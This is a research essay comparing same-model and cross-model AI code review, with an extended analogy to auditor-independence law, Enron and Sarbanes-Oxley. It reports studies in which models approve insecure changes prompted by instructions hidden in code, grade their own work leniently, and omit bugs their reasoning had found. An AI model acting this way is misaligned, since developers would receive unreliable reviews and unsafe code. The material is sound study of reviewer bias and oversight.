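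A similar effect appeared when the models decided whether to approve pull requests. The researchers hid instructions in the existing code that led the models to write insecure changes. In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve such a change when the conversation presented the change as the model's own work.

When the researchers inserted another model's fix into the conversation as if the reviewer had written it, the increase was much smaller and often disappeared, so sticking to an earlier position doesn't fully explain the effect. Khullar and colleagues conclude that the models somehow recognise their own answers. This doesn't necessarily contradict the finding that models can't identify their own code, because the two tests measure different things. A model might treat its own fix as an especially natural continuation of the conversation without being able to identify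 who wrote it.

In *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, Guey and Bougault (2026) also kept the original conversation but found no leniency. They gave four mid-sized models writing tasks with simple rules, such as using only capital letters. When a draft broke a rule, they proposed an edit that a program had confirmed would fix it. The model that had written the draft decided in the original conversation whether to accept the edit, and a different model made the same decision in a new conversation.

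Across 85 drafts, the models that wrote them rejected 15.3 percent of the good edits, and the other models rejected 20.4 percent. If models defended their own work, the models that wrote the drafts should have rejected more. The difference was −5.1 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −12.9 to +2.7. Guey and Bougault say that they can't exclude effects smaller than about 13 points. The comparison also can't separate the effect of authorship from differences in strictness between models, because the second model always came from another family. Rejection rates ranged from 8.8 to 43.6 percent among these outside models and from 13.7 to 17.5 percent among the models that wrote the drafts.

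The results of the two experiments can both be true, because Guey and Bougault's models were shown a specific correction, while Khullar and colleagues' models had to judge the work without one. An agent might readily remove the yen multiplication when a developer points it out, yet rate the code highly when the developer only asks whether it is correct. This matters for automated review because the reviewer has to find the problem itself.

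### Changing only the author's name

Telling a model in a new conversation that it wrote the code had little effect in Khullar and colleagues' experiments. Labels had a larger effect when Chae and colleagues added them to the story selections, sometimes falsely, describing a selection as either "your own selection" or the work of "another language model". The "your own selection" label raised the average score by 0.43 points on the seven-point scale, and who had actually made the selection made no detectable difference.

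All ten judges scored work higher when it was labelled as their own, but not in the same way. Six raised the scores of work labelled as their own and lowered those of work labelled as another model's. Claude Opus 4.7 mostly raised scores for work labelled as its own, while GPT-5.5 mostly lowered scores for work labelled as another model's. Labelling research proposals as the judge's own raised their overall score by about 0.2 points out of ten but lowered their feasibility score.

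Reviewers who are told which model produced the work can also be influenced by that model's reputation. In a small experiment, three reviewers saw the same 63 pairs of Python snippets, each pair with one correct snippet and one with a bug. Only the name of the model that had supposedly submitted them changed. Reviewers could merge a snippet or test it first. Testing took three minutes, and merging a bug lost two hours.

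OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b chose testing over merging more often whenever the snippet carried a name. The increase was smallest for OpenAI's models and largest for Google's Gemma models, whose names changed 34 of 126 decisions from merging to testing. Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B merged code least often when it was labelled as Qwen's and most often when it was labelled as Anthropic's. Its bias against Qwen disappeared when the instructions were in Polish. Google's Gemma 4 31B did not share a consistent ranking of authors with either of the other reviewers. All three answered without reasoning first, so reviewers that reason before deciding might behave differently.

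*Structured but Fragile* (2026) found no effect from names in another technical task. The researchers swapped the labels on plans for defending computer networks, so that ChatGPT's plan carried Claude's name, Claude's carried Gemini's, and so on. On average, the score a model gave a plan did not change when the plan carried that model's own name.

### What a fresh session and a hidden author can remove

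The strongest reason to expect a model to be lenient on its own code is that it reviews the code in the same conversation where it wrote it. Khullar and colleagues recommend using a fresh session, which removes that cause but takes more compute than a follow-up question because the model has to read the code again. Even then, if the agent explained in its pull request description why multiplying by 100 is correct, the new session will contain part of the old argument.

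Hiding the author's name is easy and stops labels from affecting the review, though their effect doesn't always favour the reviewer's own model. It leaves the code itself unchanged. Removing comments and descriptive names disguises the code more, but a reviewer may need them to find the defect. For example, a comment saying that the payment system expects whole yen would make it obvious that the multiplication is wrong.

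Neither measure guarantees an impartial review. Roytburg and colleagues found small preferences for a model's own wrong programs even without labels or a shared conversation. Related models may share such preferences. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) describes several experiments in which judges gave other models from their own family an advantage of 3 to 12 percentage points.

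Models from different companies can also share a preference for AI-written text. Żatuchin reanalysed an experiment in which five older models chose between human-written and model-written product descriptions. All five chose GPT-4's descriptions over the human ones 77 to 95 percent of the time, while people chose them only 36 percent of the time. Across products, research abstracts and film summaries, the models' extra preference for their own text averaged 1.9 percentage points, too little to distinguish from chance. Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands and acknowledges an interest in the result, but the underlying data are public. If models that review code also favour model-written code, hiding the author or buying the review from another AI company won't remove that bias.

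## Experiments on review by the same model and by a different one

The direct way to compare same-model and cross-model review is to give both reviewers the same work and count the defects each finds. Little such research existed at the start of 2026. In March, *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) noted that none of the papers it discussed had directly measured the failures that a writing model and a reviewing model share. Several studies have since come closer to doing so, and their results conflict.

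### Two reviews of the same work

In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) tested ten review arrangements on 30 pieces of work that Claude Opus 4.6 had written in Korean: ten pieces of Python code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. In separate sessions, the same model had planted five errors in each piece, 150 in total. Song ran each arrangement three times on every piece, for a total of 900 sessions. Claude was the reviewer in four arrangements. In the other six, the reviewer was OpenAI's GPT-5.4 or one of two Gemini 2.5 models from Google, with or without the original request. A program matched the reviewers' comments to the planted errors by location and keywords.

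One fresh-context Claude review found 56 of the 150 errors, and one GPT-5.4 review found 64. Both found 35 of the same errors, so together they found 85 (56.7 percent). Two fresh-context Claude reviews together found 64 (42.7 percent). The difference of 14 percentage points is statistically significant.

The mixed pair may have done better only because GPT-5.4 is the better reviewer. To check this, Song compared the mixed pair with two GPT-5.4 reviews on the 29 pieces where no session had failed. The mixed pair found 82 of 145 errors and the two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76. The mixed pair's lead of 4.1 percentage points has a 95 percent confidence interval from −2.1 to +10.3, so a buyer can't tell from these data whether to mix models or use the stronger one twice.

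Claude and GPT-5.4 also missed many of the same errors. One found 56 errors and the other 64, and together they found 85. If their misses had been independent, they would have found about 96. The counts imply a correlation of about 0.31 between their misses, within the range that other researchers found on exam questions and short texts. Adding a third reviewer, Gemini 2.5 Pro, raised the share of errors found only from 56.7 to 58.0 percent.

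The headline figures come from the first run, which was Claude's best. Claude's fresh reviews found 56 errors in that run, 37 in the second and 29 in the third. Depending on which runs Song combined, mixed pairs found 44.7 to 56.7 percent of the errors and Claude pairs found 30.0 to 42.7 percent.

As a single reviewer, GPT-5.4 found 38 to 40 percent of the errors on average, compared with 27 percent for a fresh Claude review, but a larger share of its comments were false positives. The two did not differ significantly on F1, a score that combines recall (the share of planted errors found) with precision (the share of comments that match a planted error). Gemini 2.5 Flash, the cheapest of the outside models, found 20 to 24 percent of the errors. Claude had the highest F1 on code, while all six cross-model arrangements beat all four Claude arrangements on the tutorials. Song did not test whether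 the differences within each type of work were statistically significant.

An outside model can also report false problems because of gaps in its knowledge. About 9 percent of the false positives from GPT and Gemini came from such gaps, typically a claim that a feature or tool from the author model's side did not exist.

Song excluded one run of reviews in the original session because 92 percent of the comments appeared word for word in the script that wrote the result files, and Song could not confirm that they were unedited model output. The remaining Claude records also lack raw output, and Song describes them as unverified. Song also dropped fourteen GPT and Gemini sessions that had crashed, timed out or returned unreadable text, instead of counting them as reviews that found nothing. Counting them that way would lower GPT-5.4's best F1 from 32.3 to 30.9 percent.

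Two other problems could favour the outside models. GPT-5.4 ran in a tool that can read the files in its working directory, and that directory was not recorded. None of its comments mentions the answer files, but it may have had access to them. In the first run, 20 of Claude's 30 fresh reviews were in English, while the matching program looked for Korean keywords, so Claude may have found more errors than the program counted.

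### A fresh session or the original one

The Claude reviews come from an earlier experiment, *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026), which tested whether a model reviews its own work better in a fresh session. Recall was 27.1 percent in a fresh session and 28.3 percent in the original one. Reviews in a fresh session had fewer false positives, 3.1 per piece compared with 4.2, but the difference in F1 was not significant.

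The first version of the paper reported a significant advantage for fresh sessions, based on the first run alone. Song withdrew that claim after finding the suspect records and testing all the remaining runs, but a narrower claim still held. When Song asked Claude to review the work a second time in the original session, the second review found 22.7 percent of the errors and produced more false positives than a single fresh review. Its F1 was 21.7 percent, significantly below the fresh review's 28.6 percent.

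Khullar and colleagues had found that models rate their own code more leniently in the conversation where they wrote it. Their result and Song's are compatible if the leniency comes from the model's earlier reasoning. In Song's experiment, Claude planted the errors in separate sessions, so the original conversation probably contained no argument for them. Song's comparison also changed two things at once, because only the reviewer in the original session could see the user's request.

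### When the reviewer rewrites the program

In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied errors that models made without being asked to. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each wrote Python programs for the same 116 medium and hard programming-contest problems, and both models reviewed every draft. The reviewer saw the problem and the draft but could not run the code. It had to return a complete program, either the original or a corrected version, which the researchers checked with hidden tests.

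| Author | Reviewer | Passed before review | Passed after review | Drafts fixed | Drafts broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Claude | 71.6% | 89.7% | 26 | 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 84.5% | 21 | 6 |
| Claude | Claude | 91.4% | 91.4% | 3 | 3 |
| Claude | GPT-5.5 | 91.4% | 82.8% | 3 | 13 |

Both improvements to GPT's drafts are statistically significant, and so is the damage that GPT's reviews did to Claude's drafts. Xiang and colleagues recommend having Claude review GPT's code and leaving Claude's code alone.

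A reviewer that must return a whole program can solve the problem itself and ignore the draft. Claude passed 91.4 percent of the problems working alone and 89.7 percent when it started from GPT's drafts, so it may have succeeded as a reviewer more because it was the better programmer than because it spotted GPT's mistakes. When GPT reviewed Claude's drafts, the pass rate moved toward GPT's own. In one case, GPT replaced a working program with a new design that failed. The reviewer was allowed to return the draft unchanged but was not asked to decide first whether it needed changes.

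In total, the two cross-model pairings fixed 29 broken drafts, and the two same-model pairings fixed 24. But the cross-model pairings also broke 18 working drafts, compared with 9 for the same-model pairings. They ended with 200 passing programs out of 232, four fewer than the same-model pairings. If the reviewers had only posted comments instead of rewriting the drafts, a developer could have rejected some of the bad changes.

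GPT was no better than Claude at repairing Claude's failed drafts. Each reviewer fixed three of the ten. Ten drafts are too few to rule out an advantage from using a different model, but this experiment showed no sign of one on the stronger model's code.

The experiment ran each pairing once on self-contained problems, whereas most pull requests change existing code. It counted only problems for which all six arrangements (the two authors alone and the four pairings) produced a valid program. For these problems, the cheapest way to get the highest pass rate was to have Claude write the program without review, at about $0.23 per problem. Having Claude review GPT's draft cost $0.44.

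### Bugs in real pull requests

Greptile, a company that sells AI code review, tested the same two models on real projects (Caridad, 2026, *Models are worse at reviewing their own code*). Caridad collected 500 pull requests written with Claude Code and 500 written with Codex, then compiled a list of known bugs from about 1,500 review comments, using developers' reactions and the later history of the code to decide which comments were right. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each reviewed every pull request three times. A language model matched their comments to the list, and only serious bugs counted.

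The four recall figures are 60.0, 62.0, 53.7 and 50.5 percent, and the pairing each belongs to is inferred from the accompanying text. Caridad writes that each model found more bugs in the other's code than in its own, and that each set of pull requests got the better review from the model that had not written it. Both statements can be true only if 60.0 and 62.0 are the cross-model figures. On that reading, recall averages 61.0 percent for cross-model review and 52.1 percent for same-model review.

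If the figures are instead grouped by the code's author, with Claude's result before GPT's each time, the outside reviewer leads by only 2.0 points on Claude's code and 3.2 points on Codex's. Claude would also have found more bugs in its own code than in Codex's, contrary to the headline.

Caridad suggests that a model tends to miss the kinds of bugs it often makes. Claude's pull requests had more missing behaviour, which GPT was better at catching, and Codex's had more errors in handling failures, which Claude was better at catching. The published breakdown only weakly supports this explanation. If we multiply each reviewer's recall for each kind of bug by how common that kind is in each set, the outside reviewer should lead by only about half a point. If the actual lead is much larger, most of it must come from differences within each kind of bug.

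Because the list came from comments, it leaves out any bug that neither the models nor the human reviewers commented on. The comparison also ignores false positives. Recall depended heavily on the instructions. GPT originally posted one or two comments per review and had very low recall, which recovered when Caridad told it to aim for seven to ten. In some cases, its reasoning had identified a bug that its review left out.

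Greptile has a commercial interest in the result, which it used to launch Model Inversion, a feature that detects whether Claude or GPT wrote a pull request and sends it to the other for review. A company that sells only its own model's reviews couldn't offer this. Still, the test used bugs that occurred naturally in ordinary work and, unlike Song's experiment, had each model review code written by both.

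### Twenty-four attempts on eight files

*We Fixed the Scorer First* (Kwon, 2026) shows how repeated runs can make a small difference look convincing. Kwon tested a review pipeline that combines OpenAI's Codex with Google's Gemini. Each setup reviewed eight files with planted defects, three times per file, for a total of 24 attempts. With one pass, the pipeline found the defect in 14 attempts. With a second pass, it found the defect in 18 attempts when the models could see each other's findings and in 22 when they could not. A rival tool found the defect in 9.

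If the 24 attempts were independent, a difference as large as 22 against 14 would arise by chance only 1.7 percent of the time. But repeated runs on one file tend to give the same result. In 21 of the 32 combinations of file and arrangement, the three runs all succeeded or all failed, so Kwon had something closer to eight independent observations than 24.

On five files the blind second pass did better than the single pass, and on three they tied. If the two arrangements were equally good, each of the five results would be like a coin toss, and all five would favour the same arrangement with a probability of

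2 × (1/2)⁵ = 0.0625

which is above the usual 5 percent threshold. The same correction raised the p-value for the pipeline's lead over the rival tool from 0.019 to 0.109. That tool had also returned nothing at all in 7 of its 24 attempts.

Chance affected the results more than the second pass did. Two arrangements used the same instructions for their first pass, yet one found the defect in 15 attempts on that pass and the other in 20. The second pass added three and two more, respectively, all on the same file. Kwon also withdrew the idea that a model reviews better after seeing another model's findings, because the arrangement that hid them scored higher.

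Kwon's pipeline always used both model families, so the experiment doesn't compare same-model with cross-model review, but it does give a standard for judging experiments that do. Song meets that standard by averaging the repeated runs on each piece before comparing review arrangements. Caridad also averages the runs but reports no margin of error.

Kwon also warns that a reviewer can improve its precision by dropping findings. For example, if six of a reviewer's ten findings are real, its precision is 60 percent. If a filter then removes three false findings and two real ones, four of the remaining five are real. Precision rises to 80 percent, but two real defects go unreported. A fair comparison therefore has to count the findings that each pipeline discards.

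### Same-product reviews on GitHub

*AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (Selvanayagam and Ghaleb, 2026) identified 2.8 million pull requests by AI coding agents in public records from January 2024 to mid-April 2026. An identifiable AI product had reviewed 8.8 percent of them. The product that wrote the pull request reviewed it in 208,145 cases, and a different product did so in 45,269. Both counts include 4,773 pull requests that received both kinds of review. Copilot reviewed its own work in 166,442 of the same-product cases.

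AI-written code often gets no human review. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) examined 33,596 AI-written pull requests in well-known repositories. They found that 61 percent had no review, and that 59 percent of the reviewed ones had only AI reviewers.

Three of the four products that reviewed enough of both kinds posted more comments on their own product's pull requests:

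| Reviewer | Comments on its own product's pull requests | Comments on other products' pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot | 2.35 | 1.49 |
| Devin | 1.80 | 1.09 |
| Amazon Q | 8.08 | 4.94 |
| Codex | 0.89 | 0.91 |

These averages do not rule out leniency, although a lenient reviewer would presumably comment less on its own product's code. A pull request can attract more comments because it is longer or has more defects, or because the reviewer raises more false alarms. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb did not match the two groups for size, language or project, and a small number of pull requests with many comments accounts for most of the gap. Comment counts also reflect the reviewer's style. In Caridad's test, Claude posted seven or eight comments per review, some of which praised the code.

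The records show how often products review their own output, but they can't show how often models do. Copilot runs several developers' models, so when it reviews its own pull request, a GPT model may be checking a Claude model's code. When Copilot reviews a pull request from Claude Code, Claude may be both author and reviewer. The records also count two products from one company, such as Google's Jules and Gemini Code Assist, as different.

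### Why the results conflict

| Study | Measure | Same model or product | Different model or product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Song | Planted errors found by two reviews | 42.7% (Claude twice) | 56.7% (Claude and GPT-5.4) |
| Xiang and colleagues | Programs that pass after review, both authors | 204 of 232 | 200 of 232 |
| Caridad | Known serious bugs found, average | 52.1% (inferred) | 61.0% (inferred) |
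| Kwon | Attempts that found the planted defect | Not tested | 14 of 24 with one pass, 18 or 22 with two |
| Selvanayagam and Ghaleb | Comments per pull request, Copilot as reviewer | 2.35 | 1.49 |

Song and Caridad each counted the errors reviewers pointed out and found an advantage for cross-model review. Xiang and colleagues counted working programs, a number that also depends on how often a reviewer breaks correct code. The other two studies don't measure the effect of using a different model.

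A stronger reviewer's advantage can also be mistaken for a benefit of independence. Song's reviewers were all equally independent of Claude in that they came from other companies, but their results ranged from GPT-5.4, which found more errors than Claude, to Gemini 2.5 Flash, which found fewer.

The amount of work a reviewer does can also affect the results. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) had three Claude 5.5 models review the same 90 changes to Django, a widely used web framework. Various coding agents had written the changes, which had all passed a standard set of tests, but 55 were judged wrong based on stricter tests and a manual check. The reviewers could run code and write their own tests.

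| Reviewer | Wrong changes accepted at low effort | Wrong changes accepted at high effort |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 67% | 45% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 65% | 49% |
| Haiku 5.5 | 78% | 51% |

At high effort, the largest and smallest models were only 6 points apart, while moving from low to high effort lowered the rate by 16 to 27 points. The improvement was statistically significant for Opus and Haiku but not for Sonnet. Researchers who ran one reviewer at high effort and another at low effort could easily mistake the difference for an effect of independence. Shen and colleagues note that for 32 of the 55 wrong changes, the original request may not have required what the failing test checks, so these rates may overstate the reviewers' errors.

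A mixed pair of reviews would have an advantage over a single review simply because the work is checked twice, so Song compared pairs with other pairs. A second review by the same model does help, since Claude's best single review found 56 errors and two reviews found 64, but much of it repeats the first. In *RTLReviewBench*, Mahmud (2026) asked three models to judge each computer-chip design five times. The models gave the same verdict all five times on 93 to 94 percent of the designs, and taking a majority vote did not improve accuracy.

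Planted defects are often easier to find than natural ones. Mahmud had 12 models review two faulty versions of each of 42 chip designs. One version contained a mistake that a model had made while writing the code, and the other contained a small planted change. The reviewers missed 28 of 504 natural bugs and 9 of 504 planted ones. Leniency toward their own work can't explain the gap, because Qwen models had written most of the faulty code in the benchmark and none of the reviewers was a Qwen model. Mahmud suggests that a model's own mistake is harder to spot because the model wrote the surrounding code to look right, whereas a planted change stands out.

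Song's experiment may also understate the benefit of review by a different model, because the errors were planted. Claude chose them knowing that they were errors, so they may not be the kind that a second copy of Claude would also miss.

The one check on natural errors doesn't support that. Song reanalysed published reviews of 649 faulty answers written by GPT-4 and Llama 2. One review by the author model plus one by Claude 3 Opus caught 0.5 percentage points more of the faulty answers than two reviews by the author model (confidence interval −1.2 to +2.2). The mixed pair caught more of GPT-4's faulty answers but fewer of Llama 2's. These models date from early 2024 or before and the answers weren't pull requests, so the result is weak evidence about current code review.

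### What a decisive experiment would hold fixed

Two models of similar strength, A and B, should each write code and review both sets. Let r(A, B) be the share of B's defects that A finds. The advantage of cross-model review is then

[r(A, B) + r(B, A) − r(A, A) − r(B, B)] / 2

Each model appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign as a reviewer, and likewise as an author. If A is the better reviewer, or B's defects are easier to find, that effect cancels out, provided the effects are additive. The remaining difference is the effect of the reviewer being a different model from the author.

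Caridad's figures show an advantage for review by a different model of 8.9 percentage points on the more likely reading and 2.6 points on the other. In the experiment by Xiang and colleagues, the advantage is 7.6 points in the share of failing drafts that the reviewer fixed, but this figure is based partly on Claude's ten failures. All three values are positive, which is modest evidence that a different model of similar strength helps to find defects, but none is precise enough to show how large the benefit is.

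Experiments that compare reviewers should use defects that models made during ordinary work. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb propose a benchmark that compares same, related and independent models on defects injected into realistic pull requests. Injecting the defects would ensure that the experimenters know what they are, but it would leave out the author model's own blind spots, which are the main reason to expect same-model and different-model review to differ. The list of known defects must also include ones that no reviewer reported. Stricter tests, human experts and months of real use can reveal some of these.

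Every reviewer should work in a fresh session with the same request, code, tools, computing budget and number of passes, and should report defects without rewriting the program. The experimenters should keep every finding, including any that a later filter removes, and measure false positives as well as recall. To learn what a second review adds, they should compare two reviews by model A, two by model B, and one by each, all on the same code. A separate comparison could have the model that wrote the code review it in the original session, which contains its reasons for the defective lines.

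Such an experiment would need to be much larger than most of those so far. If reviewers find about half of the defects, the number of defects needed from each author, for an 80 percent chance of detecting an advantage of *d*, is roughly

0.25 × (2.8 / d)²

The formula gives about 240 defects for an advantage of 9 points and 2,200 for an advantage of 3 points. It treats defects as independent, so several from the same pull request would count for less. The model fees would be small, since Shen and colleagues paid about $33 for 810 reviews. Most of the money would go toward finding the defects, especially those that every model missed.

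## What financial audit rules require, and whether they work

A reviewer can find a defect and still leave it out of the report, as GPT-5.5 sometimes did in Caridad's test. Auditors of company accounts must also both find and report defects, and the laws on their independence are mainly about reporting.

### Finding a breach and reporting it

In 1981, the accounting scholar Linda DeAngelo defined audit quality as the probability that an auditor will both discover a breach in the client's accounting system and report it. Rajgopal, Srinivasan and Zheng, in *Measuring Audit Quality*, count this among the two most cited definitions. It is a product of two probabilities:

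audit quality = P(finds the breach) × P(reports it, having found it)

Finding a breach depends on skill, time and access to the books, while reporting it depends on independence. If audit quality is the share of breaches that are both found and reported, an auditor who finds 80 percent of breaches and reports 90 percent of those has a quality of 72 percent. If pressure from clients cuts the reporting rate to 50 percent, quality falls to 40 percent, and even an auditor who found every breach would reach only 50 percent.

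DeAngelo also explained why an auditor might keep quiet. A new auditor has to learn the client's business, so the existing one can charge somewhat more than its costs and still keep the client. It loses those future profits if an angry client fires it. If it hides a breach and somebody else exposes it, however, it may lose other clients too. Keeping quiet pays if

chance of being fired for reporting × future profit from this client > chance of exposure × profit lost from other clients

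DeAngelo concluded that larger firms should provide better audits because they have more to lose. Suppose a client is worth $10 million in future profit and has a 60 percent chance of firing an auditor who reports a breach. Reporting then costs the auditor $6 million on average. A large firm that would lose $200 million if caught keeping quiet should report unless the chance of being caught is below 3 percent. A small firm with $10 million to lose would keep quiet if that chance were below 60 percent.

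### Enron's two bills

Arthur Andersen was one of the world's five largest accounting firms, with revenue of about $9 billion a year. Enron, an energy trading company in Houston, paid it $52 million in 2000, including $27 million for consulting, according to The Globalist's *Enron Engulfs America*. These fees made Enron Andersen's second-largest American client but were less than 1 percent of the firm's revenue, so by DeAngelo's reasoning, Andersen should have been willing to lose Enron.

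Andersen found some of the problems. In 1997 it proposed corrections to Enron's accounts, and Enron refused to make some of them. Andersen approved the accounts anyway because it considered the amounts immaterial, though they came to nearly half of Enron's net income that year. In February 2001, Andersen's accountants met to discuss Enron, including the conflicts of interest of its chief financial officer, Andrew Fastow, who was also earning money from a partnership that did business with the company. They decided to keep Enron as a client. According to Fox News, they estimated that its fees could reach $100 million a year and thought they could manage the risks.

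Enron went bankrupt that December. In June 2002, a jury convicted Andersen of obstructing justice after its staff had destroyed Enron documents, and the firm stopped auditing public companies. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then little of the firm remained.

Andersen had far more to lose than Enron was worth to it as a client, but the accountants who dealt with Enron had different incentives. Enron was the largest client of Andersen's Houston office, and losing it would have hurt the careers of the partners there long before any scandal reached the rest of the firm. A large company's reputation is therefore a weaker safeguard than it looks if the people making the decision depend on one customer.

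These events don't prove that the consulting caused the failure. Enron also paid Andersen $25 million a year for the audit and related work, and could have threatened to take that business elsewhere. A ban on consulting would have roughly halved what Andersen stood to lose, but left the rest of the conflict in place.

### What Sarbanes-Oxley bans

Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the U.S. Congress' *Public Law 107–204* (2002). Section 201 bars an accounting firm that audits a public company from selling that company any of these services at the same time:

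- bookkeeping and other work on the accounting records or financial statements
- design and installation of financial information systems
- appraisals, valuations and fairness opinions
- actuarial services
- internal audit work that the company outsources
- management functions and human resources
- services as a broker, dealer, investment adviser or investment bank
- legal services, and expert services unrelated to the audit

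The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the Act created to supervise auditors, can add to the list and can exempt individual cases.

Under section 202, the auditor can sell the same client any service the Act doesn't ban if the client's audit committee, a group of independent directors, approves it in advance. Tax work is the most important example, according to the Journal of Accountancy. The client must disclose the approval to investors. A small purchase can go ahead without advance approval if nobody recognised it as a non-audit service at the time, such purchases total no more than 5 percent of what the client pays the auditor that year, and the committee approves it before the audit ends. The auditor can sell the banned services to companies it doesn't audit.

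The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, wrote the detailed rules. FindLaw summarises four principles behind them. An auditor should not audit its own work, share or oppose the client's interests, act as the client's management, or advocate for the client. A service that breaks one of these principles is prohibited even if the rules don't list it. Alles, Kogan and Vasarhelyi argue that the SEC's final rules are less definite than section 201 about which services count as non-audit services.

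The principle against auditing one's own work guards against more than greed. Suppose an accounting firm installs a retailer's sales system that records returned goods as new sales. If the firm's auditors find the error the next year, reporting it means telling the client that colleagues at their own firm made it. They may also miss the error because they trust a system their firm designed. Both problems also arise when an AI provider's model reviews its own code.

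Two other sections deal with personal ties. Under section 203, the partner who leads an audit and the partner who reviews it must each step down after five years, although another partner from the same firm can take over. Section 206 sets a cooling-off period. A firm cannot audit a company if the company's chief executive, controller or top finance officer worked for the firm and took part in the company's audit within the year before the new audit begins. Without this period, auditors might go easy on a company that could soon hire them, or on a former boss who now signs its accounts.

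The Act also made the audit committee responsible for appointing, paying and overseeing the auditor, and barred committee members from accepting consulting fees from the company. This takes these decisions away from the managers who prepared the accounts, but the money still comes from the company under audit. Congress had public companies fund the Oversight Board too, but through a compulsory fee based on their market value, so no company can cut off the money when it dislikes an inspection.

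### What the European Union adds

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 537/2014* covers the audits of listed companies, banks and insurers. As adopted, it has a longer list of banned services than the American law and limits how much an auditor can earn from the permitted ones.

| | Sarbanes-Oxley | EU regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Banned services | Eight listed kinds, plus any the Oversight Board adds | A longer list that includes tax advice and payroll, though countries may allow some tax and valuation work |
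| Other services | Allowed if the audit committee approves | Allowed if the audit committee approves |
| Fees for other services | No cap | After three years in a row, at most 70 percent of the average audit fee |
| New lead partner | After five years | After seven years |
| New audit firm | Not required | After 10 years, or up to 20 or 24 if the country allows it |

The cap is based on the average audit fee over the last three years. If Enron had paid Andersen $25 million for each of three audits, it could have spent at most $17.5 million on permitted services, well below the $27 million it paid for consulting in 2000. Andersen could still have earned $42.5 million a year from Enron, including the audit fee.

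The regulation also limits auditors' dependence on one client. If a client provides more than 15 percent of an audit firm's fees for three years in a row, the firm must tell the audit committee and discuss the risk with it. If the share stays that high, the committee must decide whether the firm can continue, for at most two more years. This rule would not have applied to Andersen's audit of Enron, because it measures a client's share of the whole firm's fees and Andersen's dependence on Enron was in one office.

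Audit fees cannot depend on the result of the audit. A company cannot offer a bonus for a favourable opinion, and an auditor cannot charge for each error it finds. Such fees would tempt the auditor to overlook or exaggerate errors.

The biggest difference between European and American law is that Europe requires companies to change audit firms eventually. A firm can serve for up to 10 years and must then wait at least four before returning. Countries may extend the limit to 20 years if the company invites competing bids, or to 24 if it appoints two firms to audit jointly. A new firm has no past approvals to defend, and the old one knows that a rival will soon review its work. But the new firm also knows less about the business. To help with this, the regulation requires the old firm to give its successor access to earlier reports.

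### Whether consulting fees make audits worse

Selling other services to an audit client could affect both of DeAngelo's probabilities. An accountant who has worked on a company's taxes knows where its profits come from and which subsidiaries have odd arrangements, and that knowledge may help the audit team find more errors. Economists call this a knowledge spillover, an idea Simunic developed in *Auditing, Consulting, and Auditor Independence* (1984).

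Suppose an auditor who sells nothing else finds 70 percent of breaches and reports 90 percent of those. Audit quality, the share of all breaches that are both found and reported, is then 63 percent. Doing tax work for the same client raises the detection rate to 80 percent. If the extra fees lower the reporting rate to 85 percent, quality rises to 68 percent. If they lower it to 75 percent, quality falls to 60 percent. We can't tell from theory alone which is more likely.

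American companies began publishing what they paid their auditors in 2001, and researchers soon compared the fees with signs of bad accounting. Frankel, Johnson and Nelson (2002) found that companies with higher non-audit fees were more likely to narrowly beat profit forecasts. They also had larger discretionary accruals, the part of reported profit that rests on managers' estimates and a statistical model can't explain. Both can be signs that managers are adjusting the numbers and the auditor is letting them.

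Ashbaugh, LaFond and Mayhew (2003) re-examined whether consulting fees compromise auditors and found that the result depended on the method. After accounting for each company's performance, they found no systematic evidence that the fees did so. DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002) studied financially distressed companies, whose auditors must decide whether to warn that the business may not survive. Clients strongly dislike this warning, so an auditor's willingness to give it is a good test of independence. Auditors with higher non-audit fees were no less likely to give it.

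Kinney, Palmrose and Scholz (2004) came closest to testing the list in section 201. They compared fees by type of service at companies that had restated (publicly corrected) their accounts and at similar companies that had not. Fees for designing financial systems and for internal audit, which Congress had banned, had no significant link with restatements. Tax fees, which Congress had not banned, were associated with fewer restatements, as one would expect if tax work helps the audit. Only fees for unspecified other services were associated with more restatements.

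These studies give the ban weak support, but they can't show that it was a mistake. Companies choose how much consulting to buy. A fast-growing company may need a lot of advice and also have messy accounts, which would make consulting look harmful even if it had no effect. A careful company may buy tax advice because it wants its accounts to be right, which would make tax work look helpful. Researchers also see only the misstatements that come to light, so an auditor who hides one looks the same as an auditor with an honest client. An average over thousands of companies also reveals little about rare disasters such as Enron, which Congress wanted to prevent.

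### Failed inspections and accurate opinions

Evidence on how well audits work today is also mixed. The Oversight Board's inspectors recently found deficiencies in 46 percent of the audits they examined, a rate its chair called "unacceptably high". Doxey, Mathews and colleagues (2025), in *The State of Audit Quality*, looked instead at how often auditors approved accounts that later proved materially wrong. They concluded that audit opinions are extraordinarily accurate and that material misstatements seem to be getting rarer. The market value lost when companies disclosed such misstatements came to about 2.5 basis points a year, or $25 for every $100,000 of shares.

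Both findings can be true because inspectors check whether the auditor gathered enough evidence to support the opinion. An auditor who skipped half the work will still be right if the company's accounts are correct. Inspectors also choose many audits because they look risky, so the 46 percent figure overstates the rate for audits in general.

Accuracy rates also overstate what auditors contribute. If 97 of every 100 companies prepare correct accounts, an auditor who approves everything without reading it is right 97 percent of the time without catching any errors. To measure the auditor's contribution, a researcher would need to know how many errors the companies made before the audit, or what they would have tried if they had expected no audit.

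The rarity of misstatements also doesn't show that the independence rules work, because Sarbanes-Oxley banned the listed services at the same time as it introduced inspections and made executives certify their companies' accounts. Since the law covered every public company, there was no similar group still under the old rules to compare them with.

### Changing who picks and pays the auditor

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues made such a comparison with auditors who measured pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat, in a two-year experiment run with the state's pollution regulator (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

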